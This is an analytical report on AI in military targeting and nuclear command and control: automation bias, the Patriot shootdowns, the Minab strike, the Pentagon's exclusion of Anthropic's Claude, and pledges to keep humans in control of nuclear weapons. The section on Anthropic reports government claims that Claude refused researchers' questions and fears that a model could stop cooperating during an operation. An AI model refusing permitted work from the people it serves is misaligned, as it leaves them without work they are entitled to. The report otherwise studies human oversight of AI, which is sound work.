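This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some officers too confident. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign how much participants knew about AI, so those who knew more may also have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Officers have more training and stronger reasons to be careful, but they also have superiors waiting for an answer.

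Research has also found distrust of AI among officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support adopting AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. His survey measured attitudes, which may not reliably predict behaviour under pressure. An officer who says she distrusts AI may still approve its recommendation if she has ten minutes and no other information.

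None of this work reproduces what Centcom's staff reportedly did. Participants in an aircraft test see an answer and decide whether to accept it, whereas the danger in Minab was that people took the absence of a warning to mean that a person or a system had checked. Researchers could test for this by giving officers files with outdated entries, telling half the officers that software had already processed the files, and counting the errors each group found.

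### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when operators have even less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

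The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The soldiers who killed the British crew believed a missile was about to hit them and had about a minute to decide, so waiting might have seemed more dangerous than firing.

The board also pointed to the scale of the war, in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with 60 Patriot units. This created millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error rate could lead to several mistakes. Because the crews had seen few real missiles and many friendly aircraft, an alarm needed much stronger confirmation than it seemed to.

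Patriot used fixed rules rather than modern AI, and its crews were defending themselves. The planners of the Minab strike had days, and the school posed no threat to them. Delaying an attack on a building usually does much less harm than delaying a shot at an incoming missile, so there is a stronger case for making people stop and check. But more distrust is not always safer, since the crew of the USS Vincennes would have done better to believe their computer.

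### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

Supporters of these systems can argue that people also kill civilians when they are tired and working from paper maps, and that better software could prevent some of those deaths. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons not to attack it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. If that is true, software could have compared the database with the 2018 image or the 2019 note, provided it had access to them.

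This is a good argument for using AI to look for reasons against a strike, but a weaker one for using it to make strikes faster. Semafor notes that automation might be safer overall and still produce deadly errors on a larger scale. For example, a slow process that chose 100 targets and got 2% wrong would cause two mistaken strikes, while a more accurate one that chose 1,000 targets and got 1% wrong would cause ten.

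The comparison also depends on what the extra strikes achieve. If they shorten a war, they might save more civilians than they kill. The Iran war was still going in its ninth month, so there is little evidence that the extra strikes shortened it, although nobody can know how long it would have lasted with fewer strikes.

If Maven cuts a three-hour job to ten minutes, commanders could use one of the saved hours to have someone search for evidence that a target is civilian. Civilian-protection teams already existed to do this work, but the order for an overwhelming first day and the cuts to those teams made such checks less likely.

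### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude while planners were using it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began.

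On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude it from military contracts. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. American forces continued to use Claude in the war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders cannot depend on a model that may refuse an order. The government told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The government also said Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation.

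Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the restrictions more broadly on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, which is a battlefield management system.

Anthropic argues that the Pentagon punished it for its public views on AI safety. In its latest appeal, it adds that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the government's reading of the law gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that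 the company could manipulate its government model after delivery.

Neither side's preferred wording would have prevented the Minab strike. Anthropic's limits apply to machines that act without people, but people approved this target. A commander who believed the building was a Revolutionary Guard base would also have thought it lawful to attack. The reported failure was that people relied on a machine to do some of their checking.

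The courts have split because Hegseth used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it.

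On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude. Michael said the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". By April the Pentagon had said Google, OpenAI and xAI might supply Claude's replacement in Maven.

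## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have each said, in some form, that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. They are the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, they promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five made their statements about human control at different times and in different words, and the wording affects which uses of AI each could adopt without breaking its pledge.

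### From three allies to China

The United States, Britain and France were the first to make the pledge, saying in a 2022 UN working paper that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The US State Department put similar words in the original draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

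In September 2024, delegates at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text with a pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control. China did not endorse it (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024).

Two months later President Biden met President Xi in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's official summary of the meeting included a similar statement, and calls the understanding the first of its kind between the two countries. It was a notable step for China, which had long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States, but it took up only a sentence in each government's account of the meeting and set up no further talks. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast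 with two former US officials, treats it as only a starting point.

In 2024, the US Congress also made it US policy that carrying out the president's decisions must still require "positive human actions", even with AI in the system. This makes the American commitment somewhat firmer than a statement by one president, although a later Congress could change it.

### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico sponsored a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear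 Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any AI in them. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other countries how they put this into practice. The resolution does not bind governments, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

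Britain and France therefore voted against a resolution that cited their own policy of human control. The United States did the same, a year after its understanding with China.

The American reasons are only partly clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's objection that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare considers the American vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that outlook. But only five countries opposed the broader resolution in committee, and Britain and France were not among them, so these two probably objected to something specific in the nuclear text. The text describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only guarantee against their use, which a country that relies on nuclear deterrence may not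 want to endorse. It also covers the whole command system, whereas a government might be willing to make promises only about the decision to launch.

### The 2026 treaty review

Members of the NPT hold a review conference about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Before the April and May 2026 conference in New York, Russia submitted a report saying that human involvement and judgement played a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and that technological progress would not change this. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026) describes this as the first known Russian statement of its kind and expresses hope that it would make agreement at the conference easier.

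*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that proposals on human control had unusually broad support at first, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia called the language unnecessary. An early draft called for human control "at all times". On 21 May, a day before the conference ended, a new draft replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

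Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear powers want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. This may be true of Russia, which objected to a joint promise that closely resembled its own report. There is less evidence that it is true of the others, since InDepthNews says only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. The United States told the conference that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

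Keeping the passage would probably have made no difference, because the conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The conference's president said a sentence about Iran was a very important reason for the failure, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Their declaration, which People's Daily published in *Full text* (2026), has four short points. The last says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI.

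Some people had expected it to. According to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, the South China Morning Post had reported that officials from the three countries spent weeks exploring a joint statement to limit AI in nuclear command systems. The site added that nobody had officially confirmed such a text, and that diplomats sometimes use such talks to test what the other side might concede on other subjects. The omission therefore does not show that the three leaders considered a pledge on AI and rejected it.

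The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations to reduce nuclear arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired in February, and China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. But a dialogue on risks may be easier to start because it would not require China to give up any weapons.

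*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to President Reagan's 1984 address to Congress and a 1985 joint statement with the Soviet Union. At the NPT conference, successive drafts changed a warning about "any use" of nuclear weapons to one about "nuclear war", which Sethi and Samudra think implied that some limited use might be acceptable. The Shenzhen declaration's wording could be read the same way, but it is so familiar that the drafters may not have intended this.

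Trump told NBC that he and Xi had also discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good. The two countries already had a more suitable forum for working out details. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, had urged Trump and Xi to use that summit to begin talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

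### What the pledge leaves out

The statements cover different parts of the process that leads to a nuclear strike:

| Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US law, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions |
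| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole command system, including any AI |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive role for people in "the field of nuclear weapons" |
| United States, 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

The understanding with China is the narrowest of the international statements. It would allow AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses, as long as a person then made the decision. An article in *War on the Rocks* says that keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches, because these could also result from changes in how people make decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), published days before the Lima meeting, criticized international efforts for neglecting software that advises commanders.

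The American, British and French wording covers "informing" a decision, but a person who only reads an AI-written summary to the president is still involved in informing that decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. This is compatible with the American promise as long as people remain involved, even if they can check little of what the AI produces.

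The governments also have not agreed on what "control" means. A president who questions several advisers before giving an order clearly has control, but it is less clear whether one with two minutes to approve a computer's top-ranked option does. A government might even claim that people were in control if a leader switched on an automatic system early in a crisis and it launched missiles days later, although the leader would have decided without knowing what happened in between. The Lima wording does not clearly rule this out. The 2022 wording probably does, because it also requires people to be involved in carrying out the decision.

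Even a precise definition would be hard to enforce. Kimball thinks countries could monitor a freeze on missile launchers from a distance because satellites can count missile silos, but satellite images can't show whether a computer needs a person's approval. Governments are unlikely to let rivals inspect their command software, since an inspector might find a flaw that would help in a cyberattack. An inspection would also reveal little about the software a month later, because a government could update it overnight. A US agency plans to test DNA suppliers by sending them suspicious orders, but no outsider can safely send a nuclear command system a false attack to see whether a person or a computer responds.

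### Why a promise that nobody can check might still help

Supporters of the pledge think a shared norm is worth having even without inspections. Shanahan, who stresses how much the Lima understanding leaves out, still calls it part of "an important beginning". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research group, calls the national statements a step in the right direction.

A pledge to keep humans in control could reduce the pressure to copy a rival. Shanahan warns that a country could cause instability merely by appearing to put AI into nuclear command or to reduce human oversight. For example, if Chinese planners feared that an American computer could launch missiles, they might want their own automatic system. A public statement by an American president gives them some reason to doubt that a computer has this power, although they would probably not rely on the statement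 in a crisis.

The pledge might also influence decisions inside governments. An officer who objects to a proposal for automatic launch can point out that it would break a promise made by the head of state. This can work without foreign inspectors, but only if officials know about the proposal and are free to object.

Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so they have their own reasons to keep the pledge. This makes the pledge more believable, but also suggests that it changes little, since most leaders would have kept control anyway. The pledge matters more for a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike. Such a government has a reason to arrange for retaliation without them, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system, so it would also be the most tempted to break the pledge.

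The sentence about nuclear war has a mixed record. Two years after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it, their countries signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles, with inspections. The statement may not have brought this about, but it did not prevent the two sides from going further. All five recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and its leaders later made nuclear threats.

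Kimball (2026) writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but clearly not enough. Most defenders of the pledge would agree. It is harder to decide which further limits would reduce the danger enough to justify their drawbacks.

### Checking each use of AI before adopting it

One approach is to assess the risk of each proposed use separately. A risk-assessment framework would require officials to ask what could happen if the tool were wrong, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether the benefit was worth the risk. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, held a meeting of experts on AI and nuclear risk. The experts looked for ways to limit the dangers of AI in nuclear command and ways AI could make nuclear war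 less likely.

This approach would preserve benefits that a general ban might lose. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes opportunities to use AI to secure weapons against accidents and unauthorised use. A country could also adopt the approach without waiting for its rivals.

The main drawback would be the time and expert staff required. If each assessment took three months and five teams worked in parallel, a first review of the US Air Force's 100 or more nuclear command systems alone would take at least five years, and some of the software would have changed by then. Officials could start with the systems closest to a launch decision, but errors can also enter through ordinary intelligence software that nobody classifies as nuclear.

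An assessment would also depend on who carried it out. Staff who want a new tool may underestimate its dangers, and independent experts would need access to secret information. Even honest assessors would have little evidence on how a system behaves in a real attack. They would therefore be better at judging which errors would be most serious than at estimating how often they will happen.

### Agreeing on what control means

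Su and colleagues at SIPRI group the practical steps under three headings: increasing awareness of the risks, developing principles and standards, and addressing capabilities and actions. The steps become more demanding in roughly that order.

Governments could raise awareness by having officials and scientists compare views on how AI might mislead a warning centre. This would cost little and reveal few secrets, but it wouldn't require anyone to change anything. Standards would do more to make the pledge less vague. For example, governments could agree that a warning must include some evidence not processed by AI, or that the person who approves a step must have the authority and time to refuse. A government might dislike the second rule because specifying a minimum time would reveal to an enemy how quickly it could respond.

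Countries might agree to limit what their militaries can have or do, such as by promising not to use AI-assisted cyberattacks against each other's nuclear command systems. This could make leaders less afraid of losing control of their forces in a crisis. However, many of these systems also serve conventional forces, so a country would be giving up targets it might want to attack in a non-nuclear war.

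### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* project, launched in February 2026, aims at more specific limits. It takes its name from the gaps that foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading. The association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, they plan to produce a menu of policies, test them in exercises with the United States in mind, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear powers. Kimball has already suggested several measures:

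| Measure | What it would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physically separate AI in early-warning and launch systems from launch authority | An AI error could not trigger a launch directly | People would have to pass on information, which takes time |
| Automatically block nuclear use that no person has approved | A second barrier would exist if other controls failed | A faulty block could stop a genuine order |
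| Ban AI from choosing nuclear targets | People would choose targets without AI suggestions | Planners would adapt more slowly to losses |
| Report regularly on AI in nuclear command | Other countries could ask about specific uses | Governments would have to reveal some secrets |
| Stop planning for immediate retaliation | Leaders would have longer to check a warning | An attack might destroy more missiles on the ground |

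Separation would require relatively little change from the United States at present, because its officers already discuss a warning on conference calls before the president decides. It would mainly prevent a future government from removing that step. It also has an important weakness, since a person who believes a false warning can still pass it on by phone.

The ban on choosing targets would do more to limit AI's influence on the decision. Kimball also wants it to cover "adaptive targeting", in which software revises the options during a war. Supporters of AI could object that a president might then have to choose from outdated plans. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as AI, because militaries have long used ordinary computer programs to match weapons with targets.

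In an editorial for the Arms Control Association in September, Kimball proposed independent audits in addition to the reports. Domestic auditors could have security clearance and might find serious errors, but foreign governments would have little reason to trust their findings. Foreign auditors would be more convincing, though no nuclear power is likely to admit them soon.

Moving away from immediate retaliation would probably reduce the danger most, because it would help against false warnings from any source. It would also be the hardest step to accept for a country that doubts its weapons or leaders would survive a first strike. Such a country might first need better-protected forces and communications, which are expensive and could alarm its rivals.

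Several of these measures would help a country even if its rivals cheated. A country that keeps unreliable software away from its own launch system is less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Verification therefore matters less for these measures than for most arms control, such as a limit on missiles, where a country that complies while others cheat may end up weaker. It matters more for rules that slow a response, because a government may fear that a faster rival would gain an advantage.

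The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could begin without inspections. Each government could explain which steps between a warning and a launch require a person, what that person can see besides AI output, and whether they can refuse. The others could not check the answers, but they could compare them with later statements and ask about contradictions. Preparing the answers could also show each government where it had only assumed that someone was in control.
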